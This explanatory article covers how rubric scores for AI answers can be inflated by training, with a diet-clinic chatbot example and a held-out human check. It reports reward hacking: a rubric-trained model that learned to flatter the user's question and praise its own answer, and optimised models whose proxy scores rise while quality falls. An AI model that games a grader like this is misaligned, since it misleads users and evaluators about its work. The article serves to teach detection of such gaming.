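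Some evidence suggests that the standard tracks usefulness. Epoch removed a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. The Remote Labor Index applies a similar standard to freelance projects in areas such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators decide whether an AI system's work is at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. When the benchmark was released, the best system succeeded on 2.5%. These models are no longer the newest, but their low scores again suggest that a model can do well on benchmarks and still produce work that a client would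 refuse.

### What happens when models train on the rubric

A rubric can measure quality well until someone uses it to train the system. Chen and colleagues describe how developers came to do this. In mathematics and programming, software can check a model's answers and reward correct ones. Medical or legal advice has no such check, so developers have a judge model score answers against a rubric and use the score as the reward. The model writes many answers, and training makes it more likely to write answers like those with high scores.

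Before a model is trained to meet a criterion, meeting it is often a sign of qualities that the criterion doesn't mention. For example, an answer that tells a patient to test again after 15 minutes probably comes from a model that has identified the patient's low blood sugar. After training, the model may add that advice because training rewarded it.

Suppose that 50 of a chatbot's 100 answers pass the rubric before training. A dietitian who reads all 100 without the rubric approves 45 of those 50 and five of the others. After training, 95 of 100 pass, and she approves 60 of those and none of the rest. The pass rate has risen by 45 points, but only ten more answers are good. The share of passing answers that are good has fallen from 90% to 63%, so the pass rate greatly overstates how much training improved the chatbot.

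With enough training, quality can even fall while the score keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) showed this in a simplified setting in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human grades are expensive, they used one large model in place of human judges and trained other models to imitate its ratings. They then optimised a language model's answers to score well with an imitation. Both the imitation's and the large model's ratings rose at first, but with further optimisation the large model's ratings fell while the imitation's kept rising. The imitations were not rubrics, but a rubric is also an imperfect copy of what an expert wants.

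Models trained on rubrics have learned tricks that earn points without making their answers more useful. Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, found that their model learned to open by praising the user's question and to close by explaining how good its answer was. They studied answers with suspiciously high scores and added a rubric to penalise such behaviour. This worked for the tricks they had seen, but nobody can write a rubric to penalise a trick they haven't noticed.

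Public rubrics are particularly vulnerable to inflated scores, because a developer may have trained its model on them or on very similar ones. Kaul and Khurshid raise the related concern that many medical models learn from the same guidelines that test writers use for their criteria, so a high score may partly reflect a model's ability to repeat what it has read.

The diet clinic doesn't train its own model, but its engineer can cause a milder form of the problem by trying 30 versions of the chatbot's instructions and keeping the one with the highest rubric score. Testing that version on new questions would show whether it scores well only on the old ones. The test wouldn't expose a bad criterion, because a chatbot that tells everyone to test again after 15 minutes will do the same on new questions and still score well for it.

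The clinic can protect itself by keeping one measure that nobody uses for tuning. Each month, a dietitian who hasn't seen the rubric scores could give 50 answers an overall grade, and the engineer would see only the average. If the rubric score rises over several months and her grades don't, the dietitians should read the answers that score highest on the rubric to find what is earning points by mistake.
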